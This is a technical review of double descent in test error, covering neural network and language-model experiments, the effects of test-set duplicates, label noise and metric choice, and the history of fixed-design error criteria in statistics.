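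*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* suggests that a change in starting weights may have caused the second descent seen earlier on MNIST. However, double descent still appeared as the number of hidden units increased in its experiments on CIFAR images, which used the same random initialization scheme at every network size.

*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. When these networks were trained on 2,048 photographs of faces, test loss peaked as network size grew, then fell to a plateau above its earlier minimum. So a smaller network was the better choice, as in the linear example.

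### Averaging over many networks

If the peak comes from the sensitivity of a single fit, averaging many fits should lower it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a vote among five networks helped most near the threshold. However, each of the five ResNets was trained with its own draw of label noise, whereas the networks in an ordinary ensemble share the same labels.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, studied the same question with a different kind of average. They measure test error by cross-entropy and subtract the lowest value that any predictor could achieve. They prove that this excess is at most the sum of four terms:

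- **Approximation and shift** compares the fitted model's error on the real data with its error on data from the closest distribution that the network can represent. It is zero if the network can represent the truth.
- **Batch regret** is the lowest worst-case excess that any prediction method could guarantee without knowing the right weights. It can never fall as the set of possible models grows.
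- **Prior cost** is the additional worst-case excess from averaging under a particular prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data.
- **The gap between one fit and the Bayesian average** is the extra loss, in the worst case, from using the single best-fitting model. The Bayesian average combines all possible weights according to how plausible the prior and the data make them.

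Batch regret never falls, so it cannot produce a second descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the last term does. They first calculated the terms exactly for a small model that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into bins and estimates a class probability in each from 64 examples. From four bins upward, the first term was zero and batch regret rose steadily, while the last term peaked.

They then trained five-layer convolutional networks of widths 1 to 64 on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels replaced by random classes. At each width, they compared the average loss of eight ordinary networks with the loss of a combined prediction from eight sampling chains. A sampling chain adds random noise and a pull towards the prior to each training step, so the weights keep moving among plausible values. The combined prediction averages the class probabilities from ten points along each chain. The ordinary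 networks' loss peaked clearly near the threshold, while the combined prediction's loss had no pronounced peak.

In a second experiment, every label was random. The best prediction is then a probability of 0.1 for each class, whatever the image, with a loss of ln 10, or 2.303. Any of these networks can make that prediction, so the approximation term is zero. At width 14, the ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659, while the combined prediction matched the best possible loss of 2.303.

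Besides the averaging, the added noise and the pull towards the prior in this comparison may stop each chain from fitting random labels closely. Averages of ordinary networks, which lack both, needed many more members to remove the peak. With 20% label noise, the peak in error rate disappeared only with 32 or more networks, and with fully random labels a smaller peak in cross-entropy remained after averaging 16.

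Longer chains and smaller steps changed the combined loss by at most 0.019, so the contrast does not depend on those settings. Cheng and Spiegel did not measure the last three terms for their networks, and they do not know how close the bound is to the true excess. Their experiments support the view that the last term is a major contributor to the peak, but do not show that it is always the largest.

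### Learning noisy labels late

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) examined what happens inside networks during training. They gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained three fully connected networks, with seven, five and three layers. They trained the largest for 100,000 epochs and the other two for a million, because the smaller networks converged more slowly.

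Only the seven-layer network showed double descent over training time. During the first 100 epochs, it learned the correctly labelled images and hardly fitted the wrong labels. From then until about epoch 7,000, it learned the wrong labels too, and its test loss rose. Test loss then fell again, although the network still fitted the wrong labels well. The five-layer network's test loss stagnated, and the three-layer network's rose and did not fall again.

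By the end of training, all three networks fitted the clean and noisy labels about equally well, so a close fit was not enough for a second descent. A large parameter count was not enough either, since the layer sizes imply about 14.4, 9.2 and 3.7 million weights, all far more than the n × K = 500,000 at which Belkin and colleagues would have expected the threshold.

Kubo and colleagues also compared the networks' internal responses to correctly and incorrectly labelled images of the same class. As training went on, the average responses to the two groups diverged, especially in the later layers. In the seven-layer network, correctly classified test images produced responses like those to correctly labelled training images, and misclassified test images produced responses like those to mislabelled training images. Around epoch 7,000, one unit in the second layer began to respond far more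 strongly than the rest.

They propose that this unit helps compress the general pattern into a small part of the network, leaving the rest free to memorise wrong labels. Their evidence is only a correlation. The five-layer network separated the two groups about as well without a second descent, and strong units eventually appeared in both smaller networks. Removing the strong unit and measuring the test loss again would be a more direct test.

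Kubo and colleagues call the final state benign overfitting, a looser use of the term than the earlier one. They show that a network can improve on new images while fitting noise, but not that its excess error would vanish with more data.

### Why the peak is often missing

Clean labels are one reason a peak may not appear, as the CIFAR-10 plateau illustrates. Early stopping is another, because it keeps a network from fitting the last and noisiest examples. In most of the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, choosing the best stopping time removed the peak over model size. One exception was ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. With the best stopping time, they never saw extra data increase test error, but they knew of no reason why it couldn't.

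Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, is the usual counterpart of a ridge penalty in neural networks. In their summary for OpenAI, Nakkiran and colleagues say that double descent appears without early stopping or regularisation. But in their experiments, five-layer networks trained on noisy labels still had a peak in test error with a weight decay of 0.0005, much as linear regression does when the ridge penalty is too small. When they varied weight decay from 0 to 0.1 in a ResNet-18, test error also followed a double descent pattern as the decay weakened, because a network with less decay can fit more examples.

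The way researchers record results can also hide a peak. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, trained four kinds of network over many model sizes, data set sizes and training lengths, and saw no double descent. They give two likely explanations. They recorded the lowest validation loss (loss on held-out data) during each run, which amounts to early stopping, and their model sizes were far enough apart to miss a narrow peak. Their results are therefore weak evidence about fully trained networks. They did find overfitting with 60,000 MNIST images, where the recorded loss was lowest at about 250,000 parameters and rose in larger networks.

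### One pass over a large body of text

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Its training loss is usually the cross-entropy of those predictions. When training passes over the text only once, the model predicts each token before training on it. The training loss is then close to the test loss, and it cannot reach zero because the next token is rarely certain.

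Typical language model training runs are also on the data-rich side of any threshold. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is 20 training tokens per parameter, and some models have trained on 2,000 per parameter. If each token counted as one example, 20 tokens per parameter would put p/n at 0.05, far below a peak at p/n = 1. In the formula for linear regression, noise would add only about 5% of σ² to the test error at that ratio. This is only a rough indication, because tokens are not independent examples and networks are not linear.

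*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and image transformers improve with size. It suggests that early stopping and the usual training method may explain this.

An experiment with weight decay fits the same account. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained billion-parameter models for one pass over 96 billion tokens. Weight decay did not help, and training converged faster without it. The penalty would have had little to correct if the models weren't overfitting.

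### Repeated text and weight decay

High-quality text is becoming scarce relative to computing power, so developers increasingly train on the same text several times. The first few repeats do little harm. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that a token in the second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. A repeated token is worth half as much as a fresh one after about 2.7(D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is about 5.5 epochs.

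Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, so the largest had seven parameters per unique token. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, training a 300-million-parameter model for too many epochs raised its test loss. Increasing the model size also eventually raised the loss. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even after Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and the number of epochs for each.

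These results show the rise in error but no second descent. A peak might lie beyond 1.4 billion parameters, or the loss might keep rising.

Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay along with the other two settings:

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, the loss fell steadily with size. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters, which falls from about 3.8 at the smallest size to just under 3.5 at the largest. The predicted limit of 3.43 is less certain than the steady fall, because they fitted three constants to only four model sizes. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters gave a loss below that limit.

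Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and for up to 16 epochs. They recorded the loss at the end of training, so early stopping could not hide a peak. To a standard formula for the loss, they added a penalty for repetition, which in its simplest form is

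P · R · N/U,

where R is the number of epochs after the first, U the number of unique tokens and P a fitted constant. The penalty grows with model size and never turns down. A more flexible version, in which each additional epoch does more damage than the one before, fitted their results almost perfectly. That would be unlikely if there were a large second descent within the range they tested. A small or narrow one could still escape a smooth formula.

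Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty by about 70%. Larger models could still be the better choice, because the rest of the loss falls with size. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for 3 epochs reached a perplexity of 17.7 (lower is better), compared with 20.4 for a model with 700 million parameters trained for 10 epochs.

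Ordinary weight decay was also too weak for heavily repeated text in other experiments. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) compared weight decay values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in standard language models trained for many epochs. The lowest value did not prevent overfitting, and the models made better use of the data with each increase.

A few studies track the loss over training time instead of model size. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) continued training a language model on a small set of mathematical text. Accuracy was much better after 30 epochs than after one, but performance eventually declined in a run of up to 180 epochs. The paper reports no later recovery like the one in Kubo's seven-layer network. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), averaging several models' outputs reduced a similar late decline and made longer training worthwhile.

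Language models show a peak in test loss when the number of times some documents are repeated varies and the total amount of training is fixed. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reserves a tenth of all training tokens for repeated documents. For a model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens, that could be 100 million tokens seen twice or 200,000 tokens seen 1,000 times. At every model size, test loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. This is likely because two repeats hardly encourage memorisation, while a very small set takes little capacity to memorise. Between these extremes, memorising the repeated text may use up capacity that the model needs for everything else. The result resembles sample-wise double descent, with the size of the repeated set in place of the number of examples, but it does not show that a larger model would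 recover.

Fitting the training text almost perfectly does not always harm a language model's performance. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned language models on worked examples of long step-by-step reasoning. Repeating the examples improved performance on downstream tasks, and the gains levelled off once the models predicted nearly every training token correctly. The study measured success on tasks, so it does not show how the loss on new text changed.

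### What carries over from linear regression

The impossibility theorem for in-sample error applies to networks without change. Take the CIFAR-10 experiments with 20% label noise. If the test used the training images with freshly corrupted labels, every network that fitted all the old labels would have an expected error rate of

1 − 0.8² − 9 × (0.2/9)² ≈ 0.356,

whatever its width or training time.

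The rule that the threshold lies at p = n does not carry over to deep networks. The width-14 network that Cheng and Spiegel trained on 50,000 random labels has about 76,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes. It was near its threshold, although n × K for this task is 500,000. EMC avoids this problem because it is a measure of what a network can fit, but researchers have to train networks to find it, whereas in linear regression they can read the threshold from the data table.

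Roughly the same explanation for the peak applies to deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network at its threshold has effectively only one way to fit the data, and that forcing it to fit noisy labels distorts its other predictions. They suggest that training larger networks tends to find a less harmful exact fit, as Belkin and colleagues also proposed. Nakkiran and colleagues call this an intuition and leave the mechanism in deep networks as an open question. The benefit of averaging near the threshold supports this intuition, as does Jeffares and colleagues' finding that the effective number of parameters at test inputs falls past the peak. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats linear regression as a solvable model of one mechanism that also appears in networks, not as a universal theory.

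The theory of optimally tuned ridge regression is a closer match. Kim and colleagues point out that it agrees with the steady improvement they found as size increased. It does not prove their result, because it covers squared loss and fixed features. They used cross-entropy, tuned three settings together and trained with AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a ridge penalty to the loss.

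Linear theory has also correctly predicted some effects of repeating training text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyses linear regression trained for several epochs. It predicts that about four passes over a data set help nearly as much as one pass over four times as much data, and that larger data sets can usefully be repeated more times. Both patterns appeared in a language model with 300 million parameters.

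The analogy with regression is weakest for the minimum-norm solution. Unlike the regressions in which gradient descent finds this solution, deep networks start from random weights and change their features as they train. Kubo and colleagues observed clean and noisy images becoming separated inside the hidden layers, which has no counterpart in a regression on fixed features.

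## How do the test set and the metric change the reported curve?

When a test set repeats inputs from the training set, the second descent shrinks in proportion to their share of the test set. Standard benchmarks contain accidental copies of training examples. The choice between two reasonable metrics can also change the shape of the curve for the same trained models, including whether it has a peak. The worked examples below are original calculations unless a source is named.

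### Test sets that mix old and new inputs

Suppose a share a of the test inputs repeats randomly chosen training inputs, with fresh labels, and the rest are new. The expected error is then a weighted average of in-sample and out-of-sample error. Under squared loss, every interpolating model has an in-sample error of 2σ², so past the threshold

test error = a · 2σ² + (1 − a) · (out-of-sample error).

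The first term is the same for all interpolating models, so the size of the second descent is multiplied by 1 − a. In the running example with 100 training examples and σ² = 0.25, error at new inputs falls from 3.12 at 110 features to 1.00 at 202. If half the test inputs are old, the overall test error falls from 1.81 to 0.75. For any a below 1, the ranking of the interpolating models by test error stays the same, and an infinite peak stays infinite.

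If the repeated inputs also keep their training labels, the error on them is training error, which is zero for an interpolating model. The first term then disappears, leaving a test error of (1 − a) times the out-of-sample error. The second descent shrinks by the same factor as before, but interpolating models now have an advantage over others.

| Test set | 50 features | 110 features | 202 features |
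|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs new | 0.51 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Half repeated, fresh labels | 0.44 | 1.81 | 0.75 |
| Half repeated, training labels | 0.32 | 1.56 | 0.50 |
| 90% repeated, fresh labels | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 90% repeated, training labels | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the model with 202 features has the lowest error, although its error at new inputs is twice that of the model with 50. Copies must make up about 80% of the test set to reverse the order of these two. When two models have closer errors at new inputs, a few copies can change which one looks better. The regressions with 25 and 202 features both have an error of about 1.00 at new inputs. If 10% of the test examples are copies with their training labels, the errors become 0.96 and 0.90, and the larger model seems better only because it has memorised the copies.

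### Copies in standard benchmarks

CIFAR-10, the image dataset used for many deep double descent curves, has few such copies. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) found that 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-100 had the same picture or a very similar one in the training set. (The shares they report, 3.3% and 10%, also count duplicates within the test sets.) By the mixture formula, 286 copies would shrink a second descent on CIFAR-10 by about 3%, too little to matter for its shape.

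Test images that duplicate training images lower the measured error. A 110-layer network misclassified none of the duplicates in CIFAR-10 and 2.9% of those in CIFAR-100, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% of the full test sets. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the error of six networks rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. Two networks swapped places in the CIFAR-10 ranking, and the CIFAR-100 ranking did not change. All six were large enough to memorise the training data, so the duplicates helped them about equally. Barz and Denzler suspect that the duplicates may have kept researchers from publishing smaller models that generalise just as well but cannot memorise.

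Some specialised benchmarks have far more copies. Larson and Leach (2026) audited ten collections of images made from the bytes of malicious programs in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*. In the worst published split, 50.6% of test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. They then retrained classifiers on seven of the collections, with each group of near-duplicates kept on one side of the split, and accuracy dropped by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five. The smaller training sets did not cause the drop, because adding further copies of training images did not raise accuracy.

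The share of test images with a near-duplicate in training does not determine how much accuracy drops, however. Malimg, one of the audited collections, lost less than a point of accuracy, although a random split gave 33% of its test images a near-duplicate in training. How researchers split the data can matter more than which data they use. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, a random split would give 75% of test images a near-duplicate in training. The benchmark reduces that share to zero by keeping each group of near-duplicates entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

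A copy can also carry a different label. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, found 789 validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that also appear in its training set. Of these, 778 have a different label there. A standard network correctly classified 80% of all validation images, but only 29% of the 778 and all of the other 11. Eleven images are too few to conclude much from, but near-identical images showed the same pattern, with 96% correct when the labels agreed and 31% when they differed. Memorisation thus lowers the score when the test and training labels disagree, as it does with fresh noisy labels.

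A model that interpolates its training data need not fit near-duplicates of that data. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) measures how well convolutional networks of different sizes, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, fit slightly altered copies of their training images. Average accuracy on the altered copies rose steadily with network size, while average cross-entropy rose to a peak at the interpolation threshold and then fell. At the threshold, the fit was sharp even very close to each training image. A test set of near-duplicates can therefore still show a second descent, as the earlier survey with small measurement errors did.

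### Visited and unvisited states

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, offers a natural experiment with the share of old inputs. Many methods estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Under the Bellman equation, a state's correct value equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The Bellman error is the average squared amount by which the estimated values violate this equation.

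*On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features* (Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of random features in least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which fits a linear value estimate to recorded transitions between states. One test problem was a simulated taxi with 356 possible states. The training data held 5,000 transitions but visited only 310 of those states.

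With almost no penalty on the coefficients, the Bellman error over all states peaked at about 310 features, where the number of parameters equals the number of distinct visited states. The threshold depends on distinct states rather than transitions because repeated visits to a state add no new input. On the recorded transitions alone, the error was already near its minimum at 310 features and barely changed with more features. A stronger penalty removed the peak in the error over all states.

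They then varied how many states the training data covered in an artificial process with 500 states. The peak was clear when the data covered 86% of the states, smaller when they covered all but one (99.8%), and absent when they covered every state. This agrees with the mixture formula, in which a very high peak at new inputs remains visible even when 1 − a is tiny and disappears only when 1 − a is zero.

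The flat error curve in the impossibility theorem does not carry over exactly to the Bellman error, which compares the values of neighbouring states instead of comparing predictions with labels. But in a third test problem, the discount factor on later rewards made little difference to the peak, even at zero, where the task becomes ordinary regression on the immediate rewards. This suggests that whether the peak appears depends on the coverage of the test states, not on anything peculiar to reinforcement learning.

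### Where old inputs recur in practice

Fixed-design error is sometimes the right thing to measure. Curth and colleagues give agriculture as a traditional example. If a field trial tests four doses of fertiliser and farmers will use the same four doses, only the error at those doses matters. A model with one parameter per dose is as flexible as this task allows. A dose between two of these would be a new input, which fixed-design error does not cover.

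Image denoising is a modern example of fixed-design evaluation. The inputs are the pixel positions in a single photograph, the labels are the noisy pixel values, and the goal is to recover the true values at the same positions. Deep image prior does this by training a neural network on that one noisy photograph. *Optimal Eye Surgeon* (2024) explains that the network first produces something close to a natural image, but it has so many parameters that further training drives the training loss to zero and reproduces the noise. Every exact fit then has an error of σ² relative to the clean image, whatever the size of the network. A larger network cannot produce a second descent here, so users have to stop training early.

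It is hard to know when to stop training without seeing the clean image. *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a second copy of the same picture, with independent noise, would give a nearly optimal stopping time. Such a copy supplies fresh labels at the old inputs, so the error on it is in-sample error. A second copy is usually unavailable, so the method constructs substitutes from the one picture. By contrast, a denoiser trained on many photographs and applied to a new one receives new inputs.

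Coarse records also make test inputs repeat training inputs. A questionnaire with ten yes-or-no questions has only 1,024 possible inputs. If all of them are equally common and the training data has 2,000 respondents, about 86% of new respondents would give a set of answers that already occurs in the training data. A test set of randomly sampled people is then mostly in-sample. Many inputs also repeat within the training data, which lowers the in-sample error below 2σ².

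Causal inference raises a different problem because it often reuses the training labels too. To estimate a drug's effect, for example, an analyst may first fit two "nuisance models": one predicts each patient's outcome from age and medical history, and the other predicts who receives the drug. The analyst then subtracts these predictions from the data and checks whether the leftover variation in treatment correlates with the leftover variation in outcomes. If both models interpolate and the analyst evaluates them on their training data, every leftover is zero, so the estimated effect is zero divided by zero.

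The usual protection is to split the sample, fitting the nuisance models on one part of the data and computing the residuals on another. Curth argues that researchers should keep doing this despite the evidence for benign interpolation. An interpolating model that predicts well for new patients still reproduces the noise in its training patients' records.

### Clean or noisy test labels

Experimenters who add label noise to the training set must decide whether to add it to the test set as well. Under squared loss, noisy test labels raise every error by σ², which shifts the curve without changing its shape. In the running example, the error falls from 3.12 to 1.00 with noisy test labels, and from 2.87 to 0.75 when predictions are compared with the true means. The difference is the same, but the ratio grows from 3.1 to 3.8, so the percentage by which a larger model reduces error depends on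 the choice.

For error rates, noise in the test labels compresses the curve. If each of two possible labels flips with probability 0.2, a classifier with error rate e on clean labels has an error rate of

0.8e + 0.2(1 − e) = 0.2 + 0.6e

on noisy ones. A fall from 30% to 20% on clean labels becomes a fall from 38% to 32%. Cheng and Spiegel give the version for ten classes in which a uniformly random class replaces the label with probability η. The error rate on noisy labels is then (1 − η)e + 0.9η. With η = 0.2, differences shrink by a factor of 0.8. With η = 1 they vanish, and every classifier has an error rate of 90%. As long as some signal remains in the labels, peaks and minima stay where they are.

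Cross-entropy has no such simple relation, because its value on noisy labels depends on the probabilities of all the classes. Suppose one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on every test example, and another gives it 0.8. On clean labels, their losses are 0.01 and 0.22. If a fifth of the test labels flip, the losses are 0.93 and 0.50, and the order reverses. A cross-entropy curve can therefore have a different shape on clean and noisy test labels. Cheng and Spiegel's two curves differ in both metric and labels, because they use noisy test labels for cross-entropy and clean ones for the error rate.

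### Error rate or a graded loss

The error rate counts every mistake equally, while cross-entropy, squared loss and hinge loss penalise larger mistakes more. Models tend to make very large mistakes near the interpolation threshold, so these losses often show a clearer peak than the error rate does.

One experiment separates the two especially well. In *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent*, Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues (2025) built an electronic network of 32 self-adjusting resistive elements that trains without a digital processor, and trained it to sort points in a plane into two classes. They flipped 7% of the training labels, kept the test labels clean, and reduced the number of training points from 64 to 1, which raises the ratio of parameters to data.

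As the training set shrank, the error rate on test points rose steadily. The hinge loss, here the square of how far an output falls short of a safe margin on the correct side, rose to a peak at five training points and then fell sharply. With about five points, the network could fit even a mislabelled one, but only by changing its output abruptly across the boundary. Misclassified test points then got outputs that were far off. With two training points, the outputs were less extreme.

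The second descent in hinge loss therefore happened while the machine was getting worse at telling the classes apart. It would not benefit someone who cares about the number of mistakes, though it might help someone who uses the size of the output to decide how far to trust it.

A review by Liu and colleagues cites a similar contrast, in which squared loss shows double descent while the error rate of otherwise identical models only falls. Error rate can also peak, as it did for the ResNets that Nakkiran and colleagues trained on noisy labels. Graded losses do not always fall again past the threshold. The same review describes cross-entropy in deep networks as flattening out there, although it clearly fell in Cheng and Spiegel's networks.

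Cross-entropy also needs a rule for probabilities of zero, whose logarithm is infinite. Cheng and Spiegel replace any probability below 10⁻¹² with 10⁻¹², which caps the loss on one example at 27.6. This affects at most about 0.5% of their neural networks' predictions, so it hardly matters there. It matters far more in their random forest experiment on handwritten digits, where cross-entropy has a pronounced peak at the threshold and drops sharply once they add trees.

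A single decision tree at its interpolation threshold gives one class a probability of 1 and all others 0, so each misclassified image has the full loss of 27.6. A tree that misclassifies 15% of test images would have a cross-entropy of about 4.1, compared with 2.3 for guessing all ten digits equally. With a floor of one in a million, the same tree's cross-entropy would be 2.1, better than guessing, so the analyst's choice of floor sets much of the height of that peak. When two trees disagree, each of their answers gets a probability of ½, and the loss on an image falls to 0.69 if either is right.

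### Mean or median over runs

The choice of average matters most at the threshold. In the running example at p = n, each training set gives a finite error, but the expected error is infinite. The average over runs therefore doesn't converge as runs are added. It typically grows in proportion to their number, by the earlier argument with reciprocals of squared normal variables. A researcher who averages 1,000 runs will tend to plot a peak about ten times as high as one who averages 100.

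The median error does settle as more training sets are sampled. At p = n = 100, noise increases the error of a single fit by the total squared noise in the training labels, about 25, divided by the square of a standard normal variable. That square has a median of about 0.455, so the median error is about 55. The median describes a typical training set well but leaves out the rare, very large errors that make the mean infinite. Anyone who will train only one model has reason to want both the median and the mean, or better still a few percentiles.

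The reported curve also depends on what varies between runs. Cheng and Spiegel plot the mean and standard deviation over eight training runs at each network width, but the runs differ only in their starting weights and the order of the examples. The images and corrupted labels stay the same. Brellmann and colleagues average over 30 draws of the random features but use the same set of transitions each time. Bands around such curves omit the variation from drawing a new training set, which for least squares is the main source of the peak.

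### Which sizes to test, and how to tune them

A peak can fall between two tested sizes. In the running example, a researcher who tried 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 features would find errors of 1.11, 0.71, 1.02 and 1.18, which form an ordinary U. With 32, 64, 128 and 256 features, the errors would be 0.90, 0.71, 1.39 and 1.02, so the peak would be visible but look mild. Researchers usually space sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale when the range is wide, which makes such gaps likely.

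The remedy is to find where training error reaches zero and add model sizes around that point. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) describes a sweep of this kind for ResNet-18. It covers 16 widths from 1 to 32 times a base width, with steps of one half between 2 and 5 and much larger steps at the top. The sweep is repeated with three random seeds and at three levels of label noise, using the same training recipe throughout.

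Using the same training recipe at every size shows the effect of size alone. Tuning the penalty, learning rate or stopping time at each size shows the best that each size can do, and the resulting curve often has no peak. The recipe must also be good enough to reach the interpolation threshold. Dillavou and colleagues saw no peak with their standard training method because small imperfections in the hardware kept the network from fitting the training points exactly. The peak appeared only after they changed the method to tolerate those imperfections.

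The choice of validation inputs and labels also affects tuning. If every validation example is a copy of a training example with its old label, no ridge penalty can score better than a penalty of zero, so the "tuned" curve is the same as the untuned one, including its peak. Fresh labels at the training inputs work much better, and in the running example with at least 50 features, the best penalty is exactly the same as with new inputs. In-sample error gives more weight to the strong directions than error at new inputs does, but the best penalty is the same in every direction, so the weights make no difference. This would not hold in general for features of unequal variance.

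### What to report with the curve

A reader can interpret a curve of error against capacity only if its authors state:

- whether the test inputs are new, what share repeats or nearly repeats training inputs, and whether the repeats keep their training labels;
- how much noise the training and test labels contain;
- the metric, including any floor on probabilities;
- the number of runs, what changed between them, and the median as well as the mean near the threshold;
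- every size tested, and the size at which training error reaches zero;
- which settings stayed fixed, which ones the authors tuned at each size, and on what data;
- what the capacity axis counts, and whether the way of adding capacity changes along it.

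## Did the focus on fixed designs delay the discovery of double descent?

Fixed-design scoring probably delayed the discovery in parts of statistics, but it was not the main obstacle. Statisticians who studied error at new inputs missed the second descent too, because they kept the number of features below the number of examples. From 1989 onwards, some physicists and pattern recognition researchers let the number of features exceed the number of examples and plotted the curve, but few people noticed.

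### Models that stopped short of the threshold

In their 2019 paper, Belkin and colleagues ask why the double descent curve had received so little attention, and blame "cultural and practical barriers". Researchers can see the curve only if they use models that can grow past the interpolation threshold and fit them with little or no regularisation. Classical work on linear regression usually assumed a small, fixed set of features. Nonparametric statistics, which fits flexible curves without a fixed list of parameters, almost always used smoothing or penalties, which shrink or hide the peak.

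Random Fourier features could have revealed the double descent curve earlier, since their number can grow without limit. But their inventors proposed them as a faster substitute for kernel methods, and they save computation only when there are far fewer features than examples. Some analyses recommended a number proportional to √n log n. For 10,000 examples, √n log n is about 920, less than a tenth of the number of features at which test error peaks.

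Double descent was also hard to see in neural networks for other reasons. Results for small networks depend heavily on the starting weights, and this variation can hide the curve. Practitioners also usually stopped training early. Belkin and colleagues also point to network size. ImageNet has about a million examples and a thousand classes, so by their n × K rule a network would need about a billion parameters to interpolate it, more than many ImageNet networks had. This argument is weaker than it looked in 2019, because deep networks can fit their training data with far fewer parameters than the rule suggests.

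Margin theory, from the 1990s, came close to accounting for double descent. It explains how a larger set of candidate functions can help, because the set may contain a classifier that separates the classes by a wider margin. But the theory covers only classification, and Belkin and colleagues note that it does not predict a second descent.

### Criteria built for the training inputs

According to Curth and colleagues, double descent was also discovered late because statisticians often scored models at their training inputs, where error cannot fall again once a model interpolates. The group called this a "partial explanation" in 2023, and a year later Curth called it "at least as important" as the lack of unregularised models with more parameters than data.

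The standard tools of model selection support this view. Mallows's Cp, from 1973, estimates prediction error as

Cp = training error + 2σ²p/n.

The added term is the in-sample gap for least squares, which statisticians call the optimism. In 1986 Efron extended the correction to other predictors, in effect by replacing p with their degrees of freedom. Both corrections are for fresh labels at the old inputs. (Patil and colleagues later used the word "optimism" for the corresponding gap at new inputs.)

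Textbooks taught bias and variance in the same fixed-design setting. Hastie and Tibshirani's 1990 book on additive models explains the trade-off with nearest-neighbour predictions at the training inputs, the case Curth later simulated. Drawing on Brady Neal's *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), Curth and colleagues trace explicit discussion of the trade-off to at least this book, published two years before an influential paper applied the trade-off to neural networks. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, gives a similar account in the chapter that contains the sentence Belkin and colleagues quote about models with zero training error generalising poorly.

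That sentence also counts against Curth's explanation, because generalising means predicting well on new data. The textbook argument for the U-shaped curve may have come from the training inputs, but those who made it applied its conclusion more widely.

Rosset and Tibshirani find the fixed-design view everywhere from introductory courses to current research. The view suits much of statistics, where the aim is to estimate coefficients and their uncertainty, not to predict at new inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani also prove that least squares with p ≤ n never does better at new inputs than at the training inputs. The result sounds elementary, yet they could not find an equally general proof in the earlier literature, which suggests that prediction at new inputs had received little attention.

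### Statisticians who did use new inputs

Other statisticians had been estimating error at new inputs for decades. Rosset and Tibshirani trace this work to Stein in 1960 and Tukey in 1967. It continued through the 1970s and included Breiman and Freedman's 1983 paper. These authors assumed that inputs and labels were jointly normal, so the linear model was correct whichever features it included.

Tukey's criterion, known as Sp, is equivalent to

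Sp = RSS · (n − 1) / ((n − p)(n − p − 1)),

where RSS is the sum of squared training errors. For a correctly specified model, RSS averages σ²(n − p), so the criterion averages σ²(n − 1)/(n − p − 1). This is exactly the out-of-sample error for normal inputs, and it diverges as p approaches n.

In the running example, with 100 training examples and σ² = 0.25, Tukey's criterion averages 24.75 at 98 features, while Mallows's Cp averages 0.495. Anyone using Tukey's formula could have drawn the whole left side of the peak in 1967, six years before Mallows published Cp.

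The Sp formula is not useful once p reaches n. At p = n, the training error is zero and Sp is zero divided by zero. For any larger p, Sp is zero, which would give every interpolating model a perfect score.

Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from a model fitted to all the others, has a similar problem. For least squares, a shortcut avoids refitting by dividing each training error by 1 − hᵢᵢ, where hᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the projection matrix H. At p = n both the training error and 1 − hᵢᵢ are zero, so the shortcut is undefined. Cp is also undefined there when σ² is unknown and is estimated in the usual way, as RSS/(n − p).

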